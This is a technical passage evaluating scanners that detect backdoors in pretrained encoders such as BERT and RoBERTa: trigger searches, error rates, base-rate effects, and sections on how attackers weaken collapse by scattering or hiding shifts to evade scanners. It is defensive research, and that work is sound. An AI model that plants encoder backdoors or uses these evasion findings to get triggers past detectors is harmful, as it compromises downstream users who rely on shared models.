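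The term *P* still helps in practice. When Wei and colleagues tested the search on BERT-base models with POR backdoors, it took 53 runs to find three different vectors with *P*, but had found only two after 1,000 runs without it.

#### Restarts

A single search often fails because the loss surface is mostly flat, so the gradients give little information about which way to move. Wei and colleagues start with a large learning rate and cut it to a hundredth of that rate once a gradient exceeds a set size, which suggests that the search has reached a slope. Without this adjustment, the search hardly converged on RoBERTa-base.

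They also restart the search many times from different parts of the vocabulary, a strategy they borrow from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs until it crashes. They use 30 runs to decide whether an encoder has a backdoor and up to 1,000 to collect as many of its target vectors as possible.

The number of runs sets a limit on reliability. In a RoBERTa-large with a single planted trigger, only one run in 20 converged on average. If the runs are independent, 30 of them all fail with probability

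0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

In a test of such encoders, the scanner missed 23% of those with a one-word trigger and 20% of those with a phrase trigger. The calculated miss rate may match these results partly by luck, since the figure of one in 20 seems to describe the search without the adaptive learning rate. With 100 runs, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 0.6%.

The starting points may matter too. Run number *r* starts at vocabulary entry 70*r*, so 30 runs all start within the first 2,037 entries. Wei and colleagues found that rare words were harder to detect as triggers in RoBERTa-large. They suggest that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, so the seven vectors must move farther to reach them.

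#### Filtering by range

The optimiser can give the seven vectors any values, including ones far outside the range of real embeddings, which can disrupt even an encoder that has no backdoor. Wei and colleagues therefore discard a result if any entry of the seven vectors lies outside the range of values in the encoder's embedding table.

The defender is left with a target vector and a set of seven vectors that produce it. The seven vectors need not correspond to any words, so the defender may learn that an encoder has a backdoor without learning what triggers it. Some of the recovered target vectors are mixtures of two that the attacker designed, like those that appear when a text contains two triggers.

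On one graphics card, 30 runs of the search took about 7 minutes for BERT-base and 16 minutes for RoBERTa-large, compared with 2.3 hours for scanning every token individually. The search can in principle also find triggers longer than one token, but it isn't guaranteed to find anything.

### The smallest trigger that works

Feng and colleagues developed a scanner called DECREE for image encoders. It fixes the degree of collapse and looks for the smallest trigger that can cause it. The trigger has a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

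*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *t*.

DECREE minimises the sum of the entries of *m* while keeping the mean cosine between triggered pictures above 0.99. (The published formula defines *m* the other way round, as the share of the original pixel that survives, but minimising that would make the trigger as large as possible.) Dividing the mask's size by the largest possible size of an input makes it comparable across picture sizes. DECREE counts an encoder as backdoored if this ratio is below 0.1.

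Clean encoders also yield a trigger. In the examples Feng and colleagues show, it is scattered across the whole picture, while the trigger from the backdoored encoders is much smaller and concentrated towards the lower right corner, where they had placed the real trigger, a white square.

The trigger that DECREE finds is often smaller than the attacker's. A square covering 9.8% of the picture gave a result of 0.037, and one covering 19.1% gave 0.049. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns only part of the trigger. This is why a cut-off of 0.1 can also catch triggers that cover more than a tenth of the picture. Colour made a bigger difference than size. Green and purple squares gave 0.082 and 0.081, closer to the cut-off than the 0.037 for white.

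The search needs little data. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, 50 pictures gave about the same trigger size as 1,000. The search also separated clean encoders from backdoored ones when it used pictures from a different collection. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target either. By contrast, when Feng and colleagues trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder and scanned them with Neural Cleanse, it flagged only the classifier whose labels included the target class.

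DECREE's measure of trigger size suits compact triggers. The CTRL attack adds a faint pattern across the whole picture, and DECREE measured its size as about 0.23 and missed it. A defender whose size measure doesn't suit the trigger can mistake a backdoored encoder for a clean one.

DECREE doesn't handle triggers made of words. An optimiser can replace 3% of a pixel, but a text either contains a word or doesn't.

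### Searching over real words

*Patronus* deals with this by searching over actual tokens. It keeps the encoder's weights fixed and changes the triggers to reduce the same kind of contrastive loss that UOR uses to fit the weights to a set of triggers. It starts with eight random tokens. The texts containing each token form one group, and the clean texts form a ninth. The loss is lowest when the vectors within each group are close together and the groups are far apart, so a low loss indicates collapse, shift and separation at once.

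The search still needs to decide which token to try next. Let *e_t* be the embedding of the current token, *e_w* that of a possible replacement and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to *e_t*. The replacement changes the loss by approximately

(*e_w* − *e_t*) · *g*.

One backward pass gives *g*, and one matrix multiplication scores all 30,522 tokens. The approximation is only good for small changes, and replacing one word with another is not a small change. So for each of the eight triggers, *Patronus* takes the five replacements with the best scores, calculates their actual loss, and keeps the three best combinations of triggers before moving to the next trigger. That makes at most 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 trials per update, or 1,800 for the default of five rounds with three updates each. After every round, it removes the triggers found from the vocabulary so that the next round looks for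 others.

*Patronus* also has a word mode, which searches the list of 7,000 words and represents each as up to six tokens. In a test on BERT, the token mode missed the POR backdoors whose triggers were long words such as "heterogenous", and the word mode missed those whose triggers were short tokens such as "dh". Each mode found some of the NeuBA backdoors with triggers of the other kind, but a defender should still run both.

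The token mode probably fails on long words because of how such triggers work. If the encoder responds only when all four fragments of "heterogenous" are present, inserting one fragment hardly changes the loss, and the gradient doesn't help the search find the other three. The flat loss surface that Wei and colleagues describe may have the same cause. A free insertion can at least change all seven vectors at once.

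*Patronus* returns suspected triggers that the defender can read, which makes its output more useful than a vector. But across the backdoored encoders, attackers had planted only 41% of the tokens and 83% of the words that it flagged. *Patronus* attributes the others to mixtures of several triggers that formed during the attacker's training. These extra triggers don't affect the verdict on the encoder, but blocking them all would also block harmless words.

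The three searches compare as follows.

| | Wei and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | *Patronus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of encoder | text | image | text |
| What the search adjusts | seven free vectors | a mask and a pattern | real tokens or listed words |
| What limits the insertion | the range of the embedding table | the size of the mask | the vocabulary or word list |
| Sign of a backdoor | a large shift and an entropy above 3.446 | collapse with a mask size below 0.1 | a cosine above 0.9 between triggered texts and below 0.4 with the clean copy |
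| What the defender learns | a target vector | a rough image of the trigger | suspected trigger words |

### How little is enough

A strong enough change to the input can collapse any encoder's representations. If a mask covers the whole picture, all pictures become identical and the encoder must give them the same vector. Text has a similar problem when users average the encoder's token vectors. Inserting seven ordinary tokens into 20-token sentences reduces the variance between sentence vectors by 45% through dilution alone, and in five-token sentences the reduction is 83%. A defender who lets an optimiser choose the insertion and uses short enough sentences will therefore find an apparent backdoor in any encoder, even a clean one.

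So the evidence lies in how little it takes to cause the collapse. One can write this as a cost,

cost(*f*) = the smallest size of *s* for which *Vₛ*/*V*₀ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number, and compare the suspect encoder's cost with that of clean encoders. DECREE estimates this cost directly. The two text methods set a limit on the insertion instead and check whether the encoder collapses within it. They give a yes or no rather than a number, so everything depends on where they set the limit.

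Wei and colleagues set a loose limit on the inserted vectors. Their filter checks each entry separately, so the seven vectors can be anywhere inside a 768-dimensional box. The vocabulary's real embeddings are some 30,000 points in that box, and most of the box is far from all of them. An insertion that no text could produce can therefore pass the filter, which could explain why the scanner also flags some clean encoders. The number of runs matters too, since each extra run is another chance to find a real backdoor or a false one. Wei and colleagues advise more runs for large models, where they tended to miss backdoors, and fewer for small ones, where they had more false positives.

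*Patronus* limits candidate triggers much more tightly, to a single token or listed word, and the difference between clean and backdoored encoders is correspondingly wide. In a clean BERT, the best candidates reduced the variance by at most a quarter, while a planted trigger in a backdoored encoder reduced it several hundredfold. However, the search can't find triggers outside its vocabulary.

A defender could raise the limit on free vectors in steps, from one to two, four and seven, record the lowest variance the search reaches at each step, and run the same searches on a clean encoder of the same architecture for comparison. A sharp drop at two vectors in the suspect encoder would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a gradual decline in both encoders.

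### Monitoring inputs with a recovered vector

The scanner of Wei and colleagues gives the defender target vectors but no trigger words. A defender who decides to use the encoder anyway can run the sign-agreement test described earlier on each incoming text, once for every recovered vector, and treat the text as triggered if any vector exceeds the 80% threshold. To find the trigger, the defender deletes each word in turn and reruns the encoder on the remaining text. If the text still tests as triggered after every one-word deletion, the defender tries deleting each pair of adjacent words, then longer runs. For a two-word trigger in a 20-word message, this takes up to 20 + 19 = 39 extra passes. Once the text no longer tests as triggered, the classifier labels the shortened version.

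On clean texts the monitor needs no extra passes, and it slowed inference by 7% to 20%, depending on the model. It relies on the encoder still producing the same vectors as when the defender scanned it, which holds for prompt-tuning because the weights are frozen. After fine-tuning, a list of trigger words is safer than a list of vectors because the words stay the same when the weights change, which is why *Patronus* argues for searching the input side.

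The false-alarm probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶ assumes that a clean text's 768 signs match the target's like 768 independent coin tosses. Wei and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the attacker doesn't know the downstream task. That is a reason to expect each sign to match about half the time, but not to expect the matches to be independent. The entries of an encoder's output are related to one another, and the vectors of different texts share a large common part.

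The calculation would be correct if the attacker had tossed a coin for each of the target's 768 signs, since the randomness would then come from the target, but attackers don't choose targets this way. In these experiments, each target had the same sign across a whole quarter of the vector. BadCSE uses the vector of an ordinary sentence, which other sentences already resemble. If the cosine between a clean text and such a target is 0.64, about 72% of the signs should agree, and a cosine of 0.81 is enough to reach the 80% threshold. Any text similar enough to the target sentence would therefore be flagged.

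Wei and colleagues' match rates also cast some doubt on the assumption that the signs are independent. If all 768 signs were fair and independent, about 95% of clean texts would have a match rate between 46% and 54%, and the chance of reaching 70% would be less than 10⁻²⁸. They report only that clean texts typically stayed below 70%. This is weak evidence because it gives an upper limit without the distribution, but a limit so far above 54% suggests that match rates vary more than they would with fair and independent signs.

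If the signs moved together in groups, leaving effectively only 20 independent ones, the false-alarm probability would be about 0.13%. A spam filter that handled a million clean messages a day would then delete words from about 1,300 of them. But in the four combinations of task, attack and model that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, no clean input exceeded the threshold, and accuracy on clean text fell by less than 0.1 points on average.

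For images, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that needs no recovered vector. The monitor divides each incoming picture into 256 patches and covers more and more of them in random order, recording the encoder's output vector each time. A triggered picture's vector barely moves while enough of the trigger is visible, then jumps when the trigger stops working, whereas a clean picture's vector changes gradually. The monitor flags the picture if a clustering algorithm splits the sequence of vectors into more than one group. The method requires no assumption about signs, but it takes about 190 passes through the encoder for every picture.

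## How accurately collapse-based scanners pick out backdoored encoders

Wei and colleagues ran the largest published test of a collapse-based scanner on text encoders. They scanned 960 models, half clean and half backdoored, and classified 92.8% correctly. A defender also needs to know what share of backdoored models the scanner misses and what share of clean models it flags. Both rates depended heavily on the encoder and on which output vector the attack targeted.

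### The test on 960 models

The models were base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For each of the four architectures, Wei and colleagues backdoored 120 models, 30 for each of four attacks. The attacks were NeuBA and POR at the [CLS] vector, BToP at [MASK], and the name-tagging version of POR at every token. Each backdoored model had six triggers, drawn at random from 100 single words and 100 two-word phrases.

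The scanner searched each model 30 times and flagged it if any search produced a target vector that passed the filters. It always searched the kind of vector that the attack had targeted. The table gives the number of errors.

| Encoder | Clean, flagged at [CLS] (of 60) | Clean, flagged at [MASK] (of 30) | Clean, flagged at ordinary tokens (of 30) | NeuBA missed (of 30) | POR missed (of 30) | BToP missed (of 30) | POR on every token missed (of 30) |
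|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT-large | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| All four | 24 of 240 | 4 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 18 of 120 | 2 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 19 of 120 |

In total, the scanner flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6.0%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8.3%). (For RoBERTa-base with ordinary tokens, Wei and colleagues print an accuracy of 93.3%. One error in 60 models is 98.3%, which is also the value that their average for this encoder requires.)

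RoBERTa-large accounts for 27 of the 40 misses. The scanner failed to flag 11 of the 30 RoBERTa-large models backdoored with NeuBA and 13 of the 30 in which POR targeted every token. RoBERTa-base had no misses but 13 of the 29 false positives, even though its thresholds were the strictest, requiring an insertion to move its outputs by a mean squared distance of 0.5, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for the other encoders.

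The 6% false-positive rate also assumes that the scanner looks at only one kind of vector. A defender doesn't know which kind the attacker chose and has to scan all three, and each scan is another chance of a false alarm. If those errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − 0.100)(1 − 0.033)(1 − 0.008) ≈ 0.137,

or about one clean model in seven. For RoBERTa-base alone, the same calculation gives 26%.

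### Tuning, discarded attacks and the choice of clean models

Wei and colleagues tuned the thresholds and the learning rate on only five extra models per architecture, all with BToP backdoors. The scanner then did best on the [MASK] vector, which BToP attacks, with 5 errors in 240 models. It made 44 errors in 480 models at [CLS] and 20 in 240 at ordinary tokens. BToP may be easier to find, but thresholds that fit one attack better than the others would also produce this pattern. Wei and colleagues mention no clean models in the tuning. Backdoored models can show whether a threshold is loose enough to catch a backdoor, but not how many clean models it would flag.

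They also discarded any backdoored model whose training had not fully converged, and trained new ones until they had 30 per attack. Excluding these models is reasonable only if their backdoors did nothing. A partly trained backdoor may work on some texts and collapse their vectors less tightly, and the test did not measure the miss rate for such models. An attacker could stop training early on purpose. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) retested two label-based scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, and reports that detectors lack robustness and that the benchmarks used to test them are limited.

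Wei and colleagues made their clean models by fine-tuning each of the four original encoders on six classification datasets, with 20 random seeds per dataset. This gave 120 clean models per architecture, from which they drew 30 at random for each attack. The scanner flagged none of the 120 clean scans for BERT-base and 13 of the 120 for RoBERTa-base. Because all the clean models come from only four encoders, and the results varied this much between two of them, the false-positive rate for a fifth encoder could be well above or below 6%.

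*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how testing on a narrow set of clean models can make a scanner's false-positive rate misleading. Its scanner looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and the published false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. In a later run, the scanner flagged two of six clean models, and both of those had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes before comparing them removed both false positives, and the scanner still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run.

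### Do class clusters explain the [CLS] false positives?

The scanner flagged 10% of clean models at [CLS] but only 2% (5 of 240) at the other tokens. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning may explain the gap, because it gathers the [CLS] vectors of texts with the same label into clusters. The search might then push every sentence into one label's cluster, and the scanner would wrongly flag the model as backdoored.

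Class clusters may explain the false positives, but the evidence is mixed. The explanation fits the rarity of false positives at [MASK] and ordinary tokens, because fine-tuning on [CLS] does not directly optimise their vectors. However, BERT-base went through the same fine-tuning and had no false positives, although its classifiers should form clusters too. RoBERTa-base also had four false positives at tokens other than [CLS], which class clusters don't explain.

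Other explanations are possible. The thresholds came from models with backdoors at [MASK] and may be too loose for [CLS]. Small [CLS] entries could also let an encoder pass the entropy test with little real collapse.

Two quick experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One is to scan the four original downloads without fine-tuning, since class clusters can't cause false positives in an encoder that has never learned any classes. The other is to run each falsely recovered vector through the classification head of the model it came from and check whether the vector lies close to the average vector of one label. Wei and colleagues don't break the false positives down by dataset, but if class clusters cause them, they should be more common on tasks where the classifier separates the labels cleanly, such as spam detection, than on five-star restaurant ratings.

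If fine-tuning causes the false positives, users should see fewer of them than in the test when they scan a freshly downloaded encoder, and about as many when they scan a model already adapted to a task.

### Recovering all the target vectors

A defender who keeps a backdoored encoder needs the vectors for all its triggers. Wei and colleagues tested whether the search could find them all in 42 backdoored encoders of 12 types, including DeBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, with six target vectors in each. After 1,000 runs per encoder, the search had found 239 of the 252 vectors, or 94.8%. Stopping after 200 consecutive runs without a new vector would have found 228. The full search took about three and a half hours for BERT-base and a little over 24 hours for XLNet-large.

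All these encoders were backdoored, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. It also leaves out some difficult cases, because NeuBA's training did not converge on DeBERTa-large or either size of ERNIE 2.0.

Wei and colleagues also tested two encoders that NeuBA's developers had published on Hugging Face. In the RoBERTa model, whose triggers include "Kinnikuman" and "practition", the search found all six vectors. In the BERT model, whose triggers are mathematical symbols, it found five of six. This result is valuable because these are the only encoders in the study that Wei and colleagues did not backdoor themselves. But it came from 1,000 runs, and they don't report whether the usual 30 would have flagged the two models.

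They then used the recovered vectors to monitor incoming text in 72 combinations of attack, encoder and task. The attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 of them and below 1% in 40. It stayed above 15% in five, the worst being NeuBA on restaurant ratings with BERT-base, where it fell from 81% to 37%.

However, before running this test, Wei and colleagues added to the monitor's list any target vectors that the search had missed, so the 72 results measure how the monitor performs when the search finds every target vector. They argue that the attacker wouldn't know which vectors the defender had failed to find. But an attacker who can query the finished system can try each trigger and keep the one that still works.

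### Encoders with one or two target vectors

An attacker can make the search harder by planting fewer triggers, but those triggers then reach fewer labels. Wei and colleagues made 30 POR models per setting for each of the four architectures and counted how many the scanner flagged.

| Encoder | One target, word trigger | One target, phrase trigger | Two targets, word triggers | Two targets, phrase triggers |
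|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 80% | 83% | 93% |

The results for RoBERTa-large suggest that more runs may not solve the problem. If each target adds 0.05 to the probability that a run finds one, 30 independent runs should miss a model with two targets about 4% of the time (0.90³⁰) and a model with six almost never. The scanner missed 17% of the two-target models with word triggers and 7% of those with phrase triggers. It also missed 2 of the 30 RoBERTa-large models with six POR targets in the main test. Some of these encoders are probably hard to search wherever a run starts, so extra runs would help less than the calculation suggests.

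### The comparison with PICCOLO

Wei and colleagues compared their own search with PICCOLO, the label-based scanner, on 12 encoders. They planted six POR backdoors in each encoder and trained a four-topic news classifier on top of it. They ran each method 20 times per encoder, with five PICCOLO runs per topic.

PICCOLO converged in 8 of its 240 runs and found none of the planted triggers. The inputs it found changed the classifier's predictions for other reasons. The other search converged 93 times and recovered 33 of the 72 target vectors, with at least one in every encoder. Many of its successful runs found the same vectors. On the two XLNet models, all 40 of its runs converged but recovered only two of the six target vectors in each model.

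This is strong evidence that searching for output vectors suits these backdoors better than searching for labels, but it is weak evidence about PICCOLO itself. Wei and colleagues had to leave out the step that checks whether the classifier relies on how the encoder represents a particular word. PICCOLO's developers also designed it for backdoors tied to a label, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes an evaluation on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored. The comparison on 12 encoders included no clean ones, so it doesn't show which method raises fewer false alarms.

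### Detection results for *Patronus*

*Patronus* reports far fewer errors. Its experiments cover 15 encoders from eight families, and its main detection test used 436 backdoored models. These carried NeuBA backdoors or one of the two POR layouts, with either short tokens or whole words as triggers. Four other models are missing because implanting the backdoor failed. A single round of the search flagged 435 of the 436, a recall of 99.8%, and missed only a DeBERTa with a NeuBA backdoor. The abstract's recall of at least 98.3% is the figure for DeBERTa alone.

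The near-perfect result requires choosing the right search mode for each model, because the token and word modes each miss most of the triggers the other finds. Running both doubles the work and creates two chances to flag a clean encoder by mistake.

The word mode uses a fixed word list, so it can miss triggers that aren't on the list. PICCOLO has the same limitation. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which compares several trigger searches on other language models, could not evaluate PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO's vocabulary did not contain it.

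*Patronus* raised no false alarms on clean models, but the evaluation included only 15, one per encoder. If the true false-positive rate were 18%, all 15 would still pass about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

The margin between clean encoders and the limit for confirming a trigger is better evidence. In a clean BERT, the search's best candidates left each text's vector with a cosine of at least 0.88 to its original, far above the 0.4 limit, so small differences between clean encoders should not produce false alarms. However, the developers published the margins for only one encoder. None of the 15 encoders seems to have been fine-tuned for a task either, so the test doesn't cover the condition under which Wei and colleagues' scanner produced its false positives.

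*Patronus* reports that its thresholds separated ordinary words from real triggers with 98.7% accuracy. Its developers chose the thresholds using the same mixture of words and triggers, so this figure is probably a little optimistic. Accuracy stayed above 97% across a range of nearby thresholds, which suggests that the bias is small. However, the ordinary words in that mixture are easier to reject than the words the thresholds face during a scan, which an optimiser picks because they behave most like triggers.

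#### Trigger recall and the rebuilt baseline

A second experiment measured what share of the planted triggers each search found. The table gives the reported recall, which I averaged over the three attacks, and the total search time in hours.

| Search | Short-token triggers | Whole-word triggers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patronus*, full search, 5 rounds | 99.6% | 82.3% | 153 |
| *Patronus*, faster greedy search, 5 rounds | 92.0% | 67.1% | 23 |
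| Rebuilt baseline, 100 rounds | 91.6% | 69.0% | 340 |

For a fair comparison, *Patronus* uses as its baseline a version of Wei and colleagues' scanner rebuilt to search over real tokens instead of free vectors. This change removes the original's main advantage, which is that it can gradually adjust what it inserts. The table therefore compares two ways of searching over words and doesn't show how well the original scanner would have done on these encoders. *Patronus* also gives no detection rate for the original on the 436 models. The other baselines, such as pruning neurons and filtering out unusual words, block or remove a backdoor but don't determine whether an encoder has one.

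The choice of generic text made little difference. On a smaller set of models backdoored using Wikipedia text, searching with news articles instead of Wikipedia text lowered recall from 92% to 83% for NeuBA and from 88% to 83% for the first POR layout, and raised it from 83% to 88% for the second. Each difference amounts to one or two triggers, so a defender can probably use any ordinary text available.

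#### Independent tests

No outside group seems to have rerun either scanner in its original form by December 2026. The baseline in *Patronus* comes closest, but it is a modified version, tested in a paper that proposes a competing method. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, calls TABDet task-agnostic because one detector works on models for several tasks. But TABDet tests finished task models by reading their final-layer scores, which a bare encoder doesn't have.

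### What a flag is worth when backdoors are rare

Half the models in the test of 960 had backdoors. On a model hub the share is unknown but surely much lower, and this changes what a flag means. Let π be the share of encoders with a backdoor, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and α the share of clean encoders that it flags. The proportion of flags that are correct is

π*s* / ( π*s* + (1 − π)α ).

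The scanner of Wei and colleagues flagged 440 of 480 backdoored encoders (*s* = 0.917) and 29 of 480 clean ones (α = 0.060). If a hub scanned 100,000 encoders and one in 1,000 had a backdoor, the scanner would catch about 92 of the 100 backdoored encoders but also flag about 6,040 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1.5% of the flagged encoders would have a backdoor.

| Share of encoders with a backdoor | Share of flags that are correct |
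|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 94% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The scanner is therefore more useful for checking an encoder that is already under suspicion than for screening a whole hub. Someone who distrusts an encoder, perhaps because an unknown uploader advertised it for spam filtering, might put the chance of a backdoor at one in ten, and a flag would raise that to nearly two in three. A hub operator would get a list of about 6,100 flagged encoders, almost all clean. Scanning all three kinds of vector would raise the false-positive rate to about 14% and lower the share of correct flags to 0.7%.

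A clean result is more informative when backdoors are rare. If one encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor, an encoder that passes the scan has about a one in 11,000 chance of having one, assuming the attacker uses methods like those in the test.

If one encoder in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner can flag no more than about one clean encoder in 1,100 for at least half its flags to be correct. To show that a scanner meets this standard, its developers would need to scan about 3,300 clean encoders without a false alarm. *Patronus* used only 15, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 18%. At that rate, only about 0.5% of its flags would be correct, while at a rate of zero, all of them would be.

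Wei and colleagues' scanner takes seven minutes on BERT-base. At that rate, one graphics card could finish the 3,300 scans needed for a large enough test in 16 days. It would be harder to collect clean encoders that differ from one another as much as those on a real hub do, with different architectures, training data and later fine-tuning.

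## Backdoors whose collapse is weak, hidden or lost after fine-tuning

Most of the backdoored encoders in these tests came from training methods that weren't designed to hide the collapse. An attacker who knows what defenders measure would want to hide it, and whether they can depends on how much the attack relies on the collapse.

### Why collapse looks unavoidable

Suppose that an attacker wants a trigger to give every text the same label, on any task a user might choose. The user's head will draw boundaries between labels somewhere in the space of output vectors, and the attacker doesn't know where. If two triggered texts have different vectors, some possible head has a boundary between them and gives them different labels. The only arrangement that works for every possible head is a single vector for all triggered texts. (For heads with no bias term, the vectors only have to point in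 the same direction.)

An attacker can live with some failures, and the failure rate depends on how spread out the vectors are. Take a task with two labels and a linear head that has no bias term and points in a random direction. The chance that its boundary separates two vectors is

θ/π,

where θ is the angle between them. In the backdoored BERT that *Patronus* describes, two clean texts have a mean cosine of 0.6876. That corresponds to an angle of 47° and a 26% chance of different labels. Two triggered texts have a mean cosine of 0.9908, an angle of 8° and a 4% chance. To get the chance down to 1%, the attacker needs an angle below 1.8°, or a cosine above 0.9995. The triggered texts would then have less than 1/600 of the clean texts' variance.

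If a trigger must produce the same label whatever the text says, the encoder's output vector can depend very little on the text either, and a defender can measure that. This argument rests on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the attacker doesn't know the task, that they want each trigger to produce one label, and that a classification head may read any direction in the output space.

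### Attackers who need less

An attacker who advertises an encoder for spam filtering can roughly predict the classification head that users will train, which will separate spam from ordinary mail. The backdoor then only has to place triggered messages on the ordinary side of the boundary, where their representations can vary as much as those of real mail. A scan with generic text would find no collapse. The attack is less general, however, because it may not affect a user who adapts the same encoder to sort news by topic.

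An attacker may also want nothing more than wrong answers. The non-targeted version of BadCSE, which sends each vector to its opposite, keeps triggered texts as spread out as clean ones. With two labels and a linear head *w* that has no bias term,

*w* · (−*z*) = −(*w* · *z*),

so the predicted label flips every time. One might think that this gives the attacker no control, but a spammer only cares about spam, and the only wrong label for a spam message is "not spam". In two-label tasks, then, an attacker can get a specific result without any collapse. The control disappears when there are more labels. The shift remains very large in either case, but a large shift alone is weak evidence.

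The remaining assumption is about which directions affect a head's output. A user's head learns from clean texts, so it responds mainly to the directions in which those texts differ. Triggered vectors could vary in other directions without changing any label, and the total variance would then make the collapse look weaker than it is in practice. Defenders can allow for this by measuring variance only along the main directions of variation in clean text. They could also train a few hundred small heads on arbitrary divisions of generic text and check whether an inserted string produces a single label under nearly all of them. That test needs no downstream task and directly measures the effect the attacker wants.

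### What happens when attackers scatter the triggered texts

Wei and colleagues tested how far an attack can reduce collapse. They planted POR and BToP backdoors in RoBERTa-base while also training the encoder to push the vectors of triggered texts apart. They used five strengths of this push for each attack, with 30 encoders per strength. They then prompt-tuned each encoder to classify AG News articles into four topics, and separately ran their scanner on it.

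One measure of the attack's success is the share of texts that at least one of the six triggers causes the model to mislabel. The other, targeted success, is how often a trigger produces the label the model gives to the trigger on its own.

| Attack | Strength of scattering | Accuracy on clean text | Any wrong label | Targeted success | Encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 (weakest) | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
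| POR | 2 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| POR | 3 | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| POR | 4 | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| POR | 5 | 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| BToP | 1 (weakest) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BToP | 2 | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| BToP | 3 | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| BToP | 4 | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| BToP | 5 | 82% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

Targeted success and detection fall together, as the argument predicts. No attack, at any strength, kept targeted success above 18% while nearly all its encoders passed the scan. The drop is abrupt, as with POR, where two steps took targeted success from 97% to 18% and detection from 100% to 3%.

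Triggers continue to cause wrong answers after they stop controlling which label the model predicts. At strength 4, 29 of the 30 POR encoders passed the scan, yet some trigger still changed the label of 41% of texts on average. Even if the one flagged encoder had failed on every text, the other 29 would average at least 38%. At strength 3, the scanner flagged half the POR encoders, and even if the attack had always succeeded on those, the unflagged ones would average at least 55%. For BToP at strength 3, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 60% for the 11 unflagged encoders.

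There is no such minimum for targeted success at strength 3. The flagged encoders could account for all of that success, so the unflagged ones may have given the attacker no control over the label. Wei and colleagues report averages over all 30 encoders, not separate results for flagged and unflagged ones.

In the "any wrong label" column, the attacker gets six tries at each text. If the triggers worked independently, each would need to change the label of only about one text in twelve for the six together to reach 41%. That might be enough for a spammer who can send six versions of a message, but not for someone who wants a phrase that reliably gets past a filter.

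The estimate of targeted success may be somewhat too low, because a trigger on its own can land in a different region than it does inside a text, as Du and colleagues found with UOR.

Scattering also made the encoders less accurate. A prompt-tuned RoBERTa-base without a backdoor scored 92.6% on the same news task, while the POR encoders that escaped detection at strength 4 scored 88%. Users might notice the drop if they know the usual score, but they have no such score for a private dataset.

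The scanner's own threshold may explain part of the drop in detection. It reports a backdoor only if nearly all 32 texts in a batch collapse, so it would miss one that still gathered most of the texts at one point but scattered the rest. A measure that tolerates exceptions, such as the median cosine, might flag more of the encoders at strengths 3 and 4. Testing this would require publishing the spread of the triggered vectors at each strength, along with the success rates. The experiment also covers only one architecture and one task.

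### Hiding the shift

Wei and colleagues ran a second test in which the attacker tries to keep triggered outputs close to clean ones, so that the trigger no longer produces outliers. This worked less well for POR than scattering did. When the attack could still change the label of 40% of texts, the scanner flagged 60% of the encoders, compared with 3% at almost the same success rate in the scattering test. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% throughout, so users would not have seen a drop that could alert them to the backdoor.

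Geometry may explain why POR weakened so quickly. A head trained on a balanced task puts its boundary through the middle of the clean texts' vectors. A target vector close to the middle therefore lies near many possible boundaries, and small differences between the triggered vectors can give them different labels. The attacker needs an even tighter collapse to keep them all under one label.

BToP withstood this pressure better. At the highest strength, its triggers still caused wrong labels in 84% of texts and had a targeted success rate of 61%, while the scanner flagged 77% of the encoders. At two lower strengths, five of 60 encoders passed the scan even though their backdoors worked almost perfectly. The scanner had caught all 30 ordinary BToP backdoors in RoBERTa-base, but the difference could be partly due to chance.

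### What fine-tuning does to the collapse

A backdoor's collapse can fade without any attempt to hide it, because the user's own training changes the encoder. Wei and colleagues planted a POR backdoor in RoBERTa-base and compared prompt-tuning with fine-tuning on 6,000 news articles. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the triggered outputs lay close to the target vector after prompt-tuning but far from it after fine-tuning. t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together but distorts long distances, so the plot shows that the fine-tuned outputs moved but not how far.

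Fine-tuning can move triggered vectors away from their target without spreading them out. If they all move to the same new point, the head still gives them one label and the attack still works. If they scatter, the label starts to depend on the text again. Attack success after fine-tuning gives a rough idea of which has happened.

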